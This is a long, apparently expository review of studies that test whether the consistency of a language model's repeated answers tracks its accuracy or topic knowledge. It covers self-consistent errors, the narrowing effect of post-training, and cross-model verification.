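|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|

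where accuracy and agreement are averages over those answers. More pairs of answers can shrink the first term on the right. The second depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes, and measuring it requires knowing which answers are correct. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method will inherit these errors.

### Why one prompt per topic needs its own evidence

None of these results applies directly to Simione's measure, because all three forms of the consistency hypothesis compare correct answers with incorrect ones, and answers to opinion prompts are neither correct nor incorrect.

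Repeated answers to a single factual question are not enough to measure what a model knows about a topic. A model that gives AD 79 every time as the year Vesuvius buried Pompeii is probably right, but it may still get most other questions about volcanoes wrong. Drawing 100 answers instead of ten measures agreement on that question more precisely but gives no information about the others. Zollo and colleagues could use as few as two answers per question because they had hundreds of questions.

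Agreement can rank two models wrongly even when it is measured over many factual questions, because the same level of agreement can come with different error rates in different models. On the GPQA questions that Ding used to compare gpt-4.1 with gpt-4.1-mini, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 48% of the time for the larger model and 36% of the time for the smaller one.

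## Spread as an estimate of accuracy on a whole topic

Agreement averaged over many factual questions could rank models correctly by accuracy, even though it misses individual errors, as long as the models that give the same answer more often are also right more often.

### Twelve models on four sets of questions

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, tested this on twelve models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used four sets of 403 to 625 "multi-hop" questions, which take two steps to answer. The models answered HotpotQA and StrategyQA from memory. For MuSiQue and DROP, they received a passage containing the relevant facts.

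For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, with the model reasoning before each one, and scored how well each pair of answers matched. They averaged these scores over the questions and compared the average with the model's accuracy. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the two across the twelve models, which measure how close the relationship is to a straight line. With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

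| Label-free score | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ten answers with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Agreement, three answers with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, ten answers without reasoning | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, sign reversed | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Direct answer against decomposed answer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

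Agreement among ten reasoned answers tracked accuracy very well on two sets and poorly on the other two. Three answers per question worked as well as ten.

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so wrong answers always match, which may partly explain its low correlation. Another possible reason is that the researchers measured accuracy on answers given without reasoning. When they sampled the repeated answers without reasoning too, the correlation rose to 0.70 on StrategyQA but fell on HotpotQA and DROP. No version of repeated sampling worked well on all four sets.

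The result also depended on the program that compared the answers. A general word-matching program gave a correlation of −0.28 on StrategyQA for answers without reasoning. It treated a bare "yes" and a "yes" with an explanation as different, which penalized wordy models. A program that extracted only the yes or no gave a correlation of 0.70 for the same answers.

Bottman and colleagues then used agreement to predict accuracy as a number. For each question set, they left out each of the twelve models in turn, fitted a straight line to the other eleven, and used it to predict the left-out model's accuracy from its agreement. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (2.4 on HotpotQA, 4.9 on DROP, 5.2 on StrategyQA and 5.8 on MuSiQue).

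These errors look small partly because the models had similar scores. On HotpotQA, for example, all of them were between 15% and 38% accurate. A fairer baseline is the error from guessing the average accuracy every time. A fitted line with correlation r reduces the typical error to about √(1 − r²) of that baseline. For HotpotQA, the remaining error is 37% of the baseline, a large improvement. For MuSiQue and StrategyQA it is about 90%, so knowing how much a model's answers agreed hardly helped.

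Fitting the line also required an answer key, since the researchers had to know how accurate the other eleven models were on the same questions. Anyone with that key can grade the twelfth model directly. The method would save work if a line fitted on one topic could predict accuracy on another, but Bottman and colleagues fitted a separate line for each question set.

### Two routes to the same answer

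The last row of the table shows the score that Bottman and colleagues propose instead of repeated sampling. The model answers each question once directly and once in two steps, with its answer to the first step inserted into the second. The score is high if the two final answers match. This takes three calls per question, all at temperature 0.

One of their examples asks whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. Cogito v2.1, a reasoning model, answered "Clark Gable", who was her co-star. When it answered in steps, it named Vivien Leigh as the star and then listed her two husbands, neither of whom was Gable. Asking the full question ten times might have produced "Clark Gable" ten times, because the model could make the same false association each time. The two-step version exposed the error by having the model reach the answer in a different way.

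Across the twelve models, this score correlated with accuracy at 0.86 or higher on every set. The fitted line was off by 3.0 points on average, though its largest error, on DROP, was 13.1 points.

The two routes can still lead to the same mistake. Asked for the rainiest place in the state where Sandy High School is, Llama-3.3-70B answered "coastal mountains" both directly and in steps, but the answer key had "the Coast Range". The two answers can also differ when the direct one is right. Asked directly, the model correctly linked the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides to Greek mythology, but in steps it named the city, Sicyon, and then the region around it.

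The scoring may also partly explain the high correlations, because the direct answer counts towards both agreement and accuracy. A model that phrases its direct answers in a way the scoring program can't match will lose points on both. With DROP's standard scoring program, which treats "five" and "5" as different, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, the correlations on the four sets were between 0.69 and 0.97, so the link does not depend entirely on one program.

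People had already split the questions for the twelve models into steps. Someone testing a new topic would have to write the steps or have a model write them, and many simple factual questions, such as what year a volcano erupted, have no natural steps. For five reasoning models, Bottman and colleagues extracted the steps from the models' own reasoning. In that test, agreement among three repeated answers predicted the correctness of a single answer better than the two-route check did, and the two together predicted it better than either alone.

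### Small models and medical training

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each question ten times. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, and MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

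At a temperature of 0.3, the reported correlation between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the questions it answered consistently is 70% on MMLU-Redux and 91% on MedQA. Measuring both accuracies requires an answer key, so the correlations don't show whether consistency alone can rank models.

The published MMLU-Redux results give a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between the share of consistent answers and accuracy across eleven models. (This excludes a twelfth model whose results exactly duplicate another's, probably because of a copying error.) Much of the correlation comes from the gap between small and larger models. Among the three larger models, which answered 96–99% of the questions consistently, the more consistent models were less accurate.

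On MedQA the correlation is weaker, at about 0.6 across fourteen small models. Mistral-7B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of the questions and right on 32%, while Llama3-8B was consistent on 72% and right on 51%. On more than half of all the questions, Mistral gave the same wrong option at least nine times.

Sampling temperature could easily hide such differences. On MMLU-Redux, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the share of consistent answers from 53% to 11% for Llama-3-8B, and from 79% to 50% for the version trained to follow instructions.

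MedQA also allows a rough test of Simione's suggestion that spread should fall as a model learns a subject. Four of the models were medical versions of other models in the study. The table compares each pair at a temperature of 0.7.

| Original model | Medical version | Consistent answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | medllama3-v20 | 39% → 89% | 47% → 73% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 70% → 60% | 56% → 70% |
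| Mistral-7B-Instruct | BioMistral-7B | 58% → 34% | 31% → 33% |
| llama1-7b | medalpaca-7b | 16% → 19% | 19% → 29% |

All four medical versions were more accurate than the originals, but two were less consistent at a temperature of 0.7. At 0.3, only BioMistral was less consistent, and only slightly. Someone who looked only at consistency would have concluded from the 0.7 results that Bio-Medical-Llama had lost medical knowledge, although its accuracy had risen by 14 points. Four pairs are too few to show how often this happens, and the models were tested only after training, not during it.

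### Consistency in judging and labelling

Two other studies measure consistency without repeating a question. In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025), a judge model compares two other models' answers to many different questions and picks the better answer each time. If it picks one model's answer in a fraction p of the comparisons, its consistency score for that pair is 1 − 4p(1 − p). The score is 0 if the judge splits its choices evenly, 0.64 if it picks the same model 90% of the time, and 1 if it always picks the same model.

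The researchers averaged this score over 140 pairs of models for each of 24 judges and compared each average with the judge's own Elo rating. Elo ratings summarize how often people preferred a model's answers to those of its rivals. The correlation was 0.91, and a fitted line predicted a judge's rating with an average error of 35 points. If two models' ratings differed by that much, people would prefer the higher-rated one about 55% of the time.

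Most of this success came from telling strong models from weak ones. Within the weakest and middle groups of judges, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.76, but among the strongest it was only 0.12. The groups were small and Elo ratings are uncertain, so 0.12 is a rough figure. Simione's method had a similar weakness with models close in ability. Elo ratings measure general ability, so the study also provides little evidence about knowledge of one topic.

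Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, compared topics as well as models. They had four language models categorize texts from ten datasets, which covered topics such as banking requests and emotions in online comments. A much smaller program sorted the same texts by their similarity to examples labelled by people. A text counted as consistent if the small program's label matched both of the language model's labels, one given independently and one given after being shown the small program's label. The score was the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones.

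For each language model, the correlation between this score and accuracy across the datasets was between 0.72 and 0.93. Datasets that were hard for the small program were evidently hard for the larger models too, which is useful for comparing one model's accuracy across datasets. But the method needs labels for 5% of the texts, and it measures agreement between two programs rather than the spread of one model's answers.

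The score was less useful for choosing between models. The model with the highest score was the most accurate on six of the ten datasets, and Chen and colleagues call the score a reliable heuristic for choosing a model. However, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest on all ten, so always choosing Gemini without measuring anything would have given the same results. On one of the other four datasets, Gemini was nearly eight percentage points less accurate than the best model.

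### Languages and sports leagues

In a July 2026 study of Turkic languages, Galyukshev and Alimova looked for a link between uncertainty and accuracy across languages, using 11 models and 14 language varieties. How much a model's entropy varied in a single pass helped predict its accuracy, but measuring this requires access to the model's probabilities. Measures based on repeated sampling, which need only the text of the answers, showed no such pattern.

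A test on sports leagues, also from 2026, seems to give much stronger support for repeated sampling. An engineer asked four models for the total hours of playing time in one season of each of eight leagues, from American football's NFL to Finnish women's basketball. Each model answered five times per league in separate conversations, and the engineer ran the whole test twice, giving 64 combinations of model, league and run. The accuracy of an answer was one minus its relative error. Stability was one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. Stability explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.94), while the models' stated confidence explained 2%.

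The definitions make much of this link inevitable. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and one is too low by a fraction d. Then

average accuracy = 1 − 0.2d

stability = 1 − 0.447d / (1 − 0.2d)

Accuracy and stability both fall as d, the error in the odd answer, grows. If that answer is 10% too low, accuracy is 98% and stability about 95%. If it is 30% too low, accuracy is 94% and stability about 86%. Plotting such cases gives nearly a straight line, whatever caused the error. Of the real answers, 79% were within 2% of the true value, so many of the 64 points probably followed a similar pattern.

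Agreement and accuracy are also linked by construction on ordinary right-or-wrong questions. When the most common answer is right, the share of samples that match it equals the share that are right. A model that is usually right will therefore show a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy across questions. The informative cases are those where the most common answer is wrong, because agreement can then be high even though accuracy is as low as zero.

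The sports test had a few such cases. The five points furthest from the line came from two of the leagues with the least coverage online, and for four of them the answers were more stable than their accuracy would suggest. Some models had guessed the number of games in a season, and their guesses were too high every time.

To filter out these cases, the engineer asked the models for the winning team's score in each league's final, with web search turned off. If a model declined to answer for the season in question, the engineer dropped its results for that league. This removed 12 of the 64 points and raised R² to 0.995. The filter needs no answer key and is reasonable, because a refusal may show that a model lacks knowledge of a league. But it works only with models that decline to answer rather than guess, and Gemini 3 Flash always guessed.

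Web search was on for the main question, so the models could look up the number of teams and games. Their answers varied partly because of the pages they found and how they did the arithmetic. In two of the outlying results, for example, a model had once given total game time for the NFL instead of playing time. The test may give some indication of how reliable a model is with web search, but it doesn't isolate what the model itself knows.

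### From a ranking to a number

A user may want to know whether a model is right 60% or 90% of the time, not just whether it is more accurate than another model. Average agreement usually can't be read as accuracy, because consistent errors raise it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that, across four sets of financial questions, 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the answer never changed. At these rates, a model that got 30 of 100 such questions wrong would have about 18 errors with a consistency of at least 0.8, including 14 where the answer never changed.

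The same problem arises with a model's own probabilities. Hu, Wen and colleagues' *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compared twelve ways of estimating accuracy without labelling the test questions. The main tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ten datasets. All the methods use a single pass through each question, so the study doesn't test repeated sampling, but it does show what is needed to turn uncertainty into an estimate of accuracy.

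Using average confidence directly as the estimate missed the true score by an average of 29 percentage points, the largest error among the five methods that don't fit a regression. That figure is somewhat unfair to the method, because on three datasets the model wrote free text and its "confidence" was a rescaled score, not a probability. On the other seven, where the model chose between fixed options, the average error was still about 20 points.

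The researchers also fitted regressions on sets of labelled questions to learn how confidence or uncertainty related to accuracy. Estimates from the best regressions were off by 3.4 points on average. Using the model's average accuracy on the labelled questions as the estimate, and ignoring its uncertainty, gave an error of 3.5 points. Nearly all of the improvement over raw confidence therefore came from having labels for similar questions. Regressions that used small neural networks did far worse than raw confidence, with estimates mostly off by about 70 points.

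Labels from a different dataset were much less dependable. Hu and colleagues fitted each method on one dataset, tested it on another, and reported the best method for each pair. When they fitted on common-sense reading questions and tested on spotting invented content in summaries, even the best method's estimate was off by 25 points. Methods fitted on MMLU did better, with the best ones off by only 3 to 4 points on six other datasets. Someone with a new topic and no labels can't tell which of these cases applies, or which method will be best.

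### The price of a few labels

A simple alternative is to grade a small random sample of answers. With 100 graded questions and a model that is right 80% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of four percentage points, so it is off by about 3.2 points on average. This average error can be compared directly with the errors above, and halving it takes four times as many graded questions.

A user could match the 4.6-point error of Bottman and colleagues' agreement line by grading about 50 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, or about 75 from one that is right half the time. Matching the 3.0-point error of the two-route check would take about 115 or 175 answers for the same two models. By comparison, sampling ten answers to each of 500 questions takes 5,000 calls for every new model, and the fitted line also requires the accuracy of other models. An expert needs some hours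 to write an answer key for 75 questions, but the key can be reused for every later model.

Choosing between two models can take even fewer labels. If both models give the same answer to a question, they are either both right or both wrong, so the question doesn't affect which one scores higher. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and differ on 30. An expert needs to check only those 30. If the first model is right on 15 of them, the second on 5 and neither on the other 10, the first leads by exactly 10 points on the full list. The standard error of that lead is about 4.4 points, compared with about 6 if the two models had answered separate lists of 100 questions and scored 80% and 70%.

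Agreement can also improve an accuracy estimate based on a small set of labels. Suppose a model's average agreement is 85% over 1,000 questions, and an expert grades a random 100 of them. On those 100, agreement averages 87% and accuracy is 70%, a gap of 17 points. The higher agreement suggests that the graded questions were slightly easier than average. Subtracting the gap from the overall agreement gives an estimated accuracy of 68% for all 1,000 questions. This works even if the model is badly overconfident, because the labels are used to measure the overconfidence.

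How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between agreement and correctness on single questions. If the adjustment is scaled to suit the data and there are many unlabelled questions, n labels give about as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the adjustment. Ding found correlations of 0.20 to 0.59, which would make 100 labels equivalent to between 104 and 153. These are rank correlations, so the figures are only a rough guide.

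## Low spread without knowledge

A wrong answer that a model always repeats has the same low spread as a correct answer it knows, but the measure can still rank models correctly despite such errors. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time, repeats one wrong answer to each of another 10, and gives varying wrong answers to the other 30. For a better model, the numbers are 80, 10 and 10. Counting the questions with a stable answer gives 70 for the first model and 90 for the second. Both counts overstate accuracy by 10 questions, but they put the models in the right order. The order can be wrong when the weaker model has many more repeated errors than the better one, which differences in training can cause.

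### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition of a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take a model's answer at a temperature of 0 and, if it is wrong, draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the original, and inconsistent if even one differs. A higher temperature or more samples would therefore turn some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones.

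Tan and colleagues then built two test sets for each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both sets had the same number of right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC values for four ways of detecting errors.

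| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. An answer that never changes has zero entropy, so a right answer can tie with it but can't have lower entropy. If 92% of the right answers also never changed, the ties alone would give an AUROC of 0.46, which is the value for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. The other three methods' decline is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it. Even a classifier with access to the model's internal state and labelled examples was worse at distinguishing self-consistent errors from right answers.

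Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Spread should therefore rank a small and a large model from the same family correctly, as in the example above. But repeated errors make up a larger share of the larger model's errors (half for the better model in the example, against a quarter for the other), so disagreement among its answers reveals a smaller share of its mistakes.

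### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out popular false beliefs. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 of these questions at a temperature of 1. On 40% of them, all ten answers fell into a single group of similar meaning. Semantic entropy is zero on those questions whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the share only to 38%.

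The 40% depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu got it by comparing the word pairs that two answers shared, but grouping by embeddings gave 79%. On a 200-question subset that included questions with varied answers, semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only about 0.51. That figure may be too low, because grading mistakes tend to pull an AUROC towards 0.5. A language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

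A model can repeat a misconception even when its internal state separates the true answer from the false one. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) on the internal states of 11 models as they processed correct and incorrect answers. On TruthfulQA, the probes had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97, far higher than semantic entropy's. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary question sets, so spread was weaker specifically on misconceptions.

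A probe doesn't solve the problem for someone with a new topic and no answer key, because it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Cho and colleagues also tested it on answers they supplied, not on answers the models wrote. Probes trained on one dataset did little better than chance on others, with AUROC from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised AUROC to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

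### Finance questions

Self-consistent errors also occur on professional subjects and in recent models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions, 200 from each of four sets. Two sets cover levels 1 and 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, one covers the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exams, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rephrasing it, translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text. They wrote three versions for each kind of change and checked the model's answer to each version against its answer to the original question.

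Although 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, consistency was still a good sign:

| | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All cases | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. The consistent group still contained most of the errors because it made up 90% of the cases. A user who kept only the consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

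The researchers also report that the result hardly changes with the threshold, and take this as evidence that it is not an artefact. Their formula for multiple-choice questions explains much of this stability. Consistency is 1 − H/log n, where H is the entropy of the n answers. When three of four answers match, the score is 0.59, and the next possible score is 1. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 therefore selects the same sets of four answers, those in which all four match. The 23,170 cases also come from only 800 questions, so a repeated mistake on one question can count many times.

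The published counts imply that the models were wrong in about 9% of cases on both CMT and FinQA. Consistency was below 0.8 for 40% of the wrong answers on CMT, but for only 17% on FinQA. Errors can therefore be much harder to detect from consistency on one topic than on another with the same accuracy, which is a problem for anyone using consistency to decide which topics a model knows well.

The wording of the prompt changed each time in these tests, so they did not measure plain resampling. Of the ten changes, the closest to plain resampling was repeating the question with different instructions for reasoning. Both models were consistently wrong in about 5% of those cases, close to the overall rate. A model that repeats an error when the prompt is reworded would probably also repeat it when the prompt stays the same, so plain resampling might well have left even more errors undetected.

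### The effect of reasoning

When Althoubi switched reasoning on in two Qwen3 models, their wrong answers became more alike. The measure was error collision, the chance that two wrong answers match, estimated from eight answers to each problem. If n of the eight are wrong, and wrong answer a appears nₐ times, the estimate is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose a model is asked eight times what year Vesuvius buried Pompeii and gives six wrong answers, AD 70 four times and AD 62 twice. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47. Althoubi averaged C over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

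| Benchmark | 8B model, reasoning off → on | 32B model, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open-ended mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME (open-ended mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (open-ended mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

Error collision rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. But the comparisons involve only two models, so they are not fully independent, and several of the individual differences are within the margin of error.

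A more serious concern is that reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the remaining errors come from different, presumably harder problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong answers on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both conditions. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. In the other nine, error collision still rose with reasoning, by nearly as much as before (a median of 0.124 against 0.133).

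Reasoning also improves accuracy, which has the opposite effect. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, and from 47% to 34% for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond. The remaining errors, however, are more likely to repeat.

The size of the effect on model comparisons depends on accuracy. Under the formula that links agreement to accuracy and error collision, raising the collision from 0.65 to 0.77 adds 3 percentage points to agreement for a model that is right half the time, and about 8 points for one that is right a fifth of the time. A reasoning model will therefore look somewhat better than an equally accurate model that doesn't reason, with the largest gap on topics where both are least accurate.

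### How post-training narrows the answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. They often then use preference training, which makes the model favour the kinds of answers people prefer, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. These stages can greatly change how concentrated the model's probabilities are without adding much factual knowledge.

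*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 97 → 1,366 |
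| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 104 → 2,061 |

After tuning, confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to those questions at a temperature of 0.7, the tuned models repeated the false answer every time in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the tuned ones. The tuned models also gave more confident answers overall, so a user who took confidence as a sign of knowledge would have picked the less accurate version in all five pairs.

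The drop in accuracy may be partly due to how the models were tested. The base models saw a few worked examples before each question, while the tuned models answered in their usual chat format, and a program graded both by searching for the expected name. The chat format also accounted for part of the rise in confident errors, but when Huang and colleagues removed it for three models, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions.

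How much a model's answers narrow depends on its training recipe. Liu measured the share of TruthfulQA questions on which all ten answers had the same meaning. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1% in the base model and 28.5% in the tuned one. For the tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, it was 5.5% and 1%. In a series of models built on Mistral, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers and to 4% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Another series, built on Llama, ended at 0.5% despite training with both DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu did not match the models for knowledge, but the differences between recipes are large enough that two models with equal knowledge can probably differ in spread.

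Training a model to imitate examples doesn't always narrow its outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's outputs can be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data, and that this kind of training can correct either problem. Its review of earlier work, though, links preference training to lower diversity.

### Why opinion prompts are especially exposed

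Simione's prompt asks for a favourite thing to discuss, and preference training should narrow the answers to such questions more than most. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this narrowing to the people who compare answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters gave higher overall scores to the response that was more probable under a base model.

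Let α be the strength of this preference for typical text, and β the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its base version during training. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

(base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which sharpens the distribution as a lower temperature would. On a factual question, the reward for a correct answer can outweigh this effect. When many answers are equally good, as when a model is asked for its favourite thing about volcanoes, only typicality separates them.

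Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Suppose a base model would answer "magma" 30% of the time, "eruptions" 25%, "lava" 20%, "Pompeii" 15% and "ash" 10%. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the shares become about 73%, 21%, 5%, 1% and almost 0%. If the embedding treats the words as unrelated, the response dispersion falls from 5 to 3, although the model has learned nothing new about volcanoes. A developer who set β at 0.57 would get a γ of 2 and a dispersion of 4 from the same base model and preferences.

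Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions in the role of people with a given age, income, political party and other traits. They ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 57% of the combinations, the model chose the same option all 50 times. Its arbitrary choices also varied little. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of the calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

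Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 calls. This consistency did not reflect what the model knew, because when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

They also traced the effect through training by measuring how much of a model's probability was in the wrong place when it tried to follow such a distribution. For OLMo-2, the average error was 24% in the base version and rose to 32%, 41% and 44% over three successive stages of post-training. For Qwen2.5, it was 20% in the base version and 54% in the instruction-tuned one. A third version, with trillions more tokens of pretraining but no instruction tuning, had an error of only 17%. Instruction tuning, rather than more training text, had narrowed the choices. The survey questions had five fixed options and the other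 tasks had stated targets, so the experiment doesn't cover free one-word opinions.

Post-training may particularly narrow one-word answers because much of the narrowing happens at the start of a response, which in their case is the whole answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes how post-training concentrates a model's probability at the start of its output, and how reasoning extends the effect to later parts.

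The evidence on longer open-ended responses is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used embeddings to measure how similar the responses were. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but in 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. One model's average similarity was above 0.9 on 61% of the requests, while another's was above 0.9 on only 23%.

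But responses to the same request inevitably share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–32% of response pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this. In the paper's own test of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. Neither study compared the models with a matched group of people, so it is unclear how unusual this repetition is.

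Prompting can restore some variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Asking for favourite volcano topics this way would reduce the influence of post-training on the comparison and bring the spread closer to the base model's, but there would still be no clear reason to expect the spread to track what the model knows about volcanoes.

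### Training for consistency alone

If users began to choose models by response dispersion, a developer could lower a model's dispersion without teaching it anything. Fine-tuning the model to answer "magma" whenever someone asks for its favourite thing to discuss about volcanoes would reduce its dispersion on that question to 1. The developer could do the same for factual questions by rewarding the model for matching its own earlier answers, since a wrong answer repeated every time would receive the full reward. A developer might also lower dispersion unintentionally, by training a model to give the predictable answers that customers often want.

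A developer can also game an ordinary benchmark by training a model on its questions, but that model at least learns the right answers to them. A model trained only for consistency may not learn any right answers.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that confidence can rise as accuracy falls. They trained an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B with DPO on the same preference data for up to ten passes. After one pass, the model was 47.6% accurate and made 1,630 confident errors. After eight passes, it was 43.8% accurate and made 2,409. The researchers attribute this to the DPO objective, which rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, however wide it already is. When they capped the gap, accuracy after eight passes was still 47.6% and confident errors fell slightly to 1,559.

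The training data did not directly reward consistency, and Huang and colleagues measured probabilities, not response dispersion. Still, their result is a reason for caution about Simione's suggestion that falling dispersion during fine-tuning could show that a model is learning. The model grew more confident as it got worse, so a developer who tracked only its confidence would have kept training it.

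### Checking with a different model

The main proposed remedy for errors that a model always repeats is to use a second model, which may not repeat them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a second model's internal state to their classifier raised its AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, but the classifier still needed labelled answers for training.

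A method by Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, needs no labels. One model answers the question once, and a second model, the verifier, processes the question and that answer without writing anything itself. If the answer has T tokens and the verifier gives token t the probability pₜ, the score is

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

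A high score means the verifier gave the answer a low probability. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives "1942" a low probability. If the year were a single token, a probability of 0.02 would give a score of 50, and a probability of 0.8 would give a score of 1.25.

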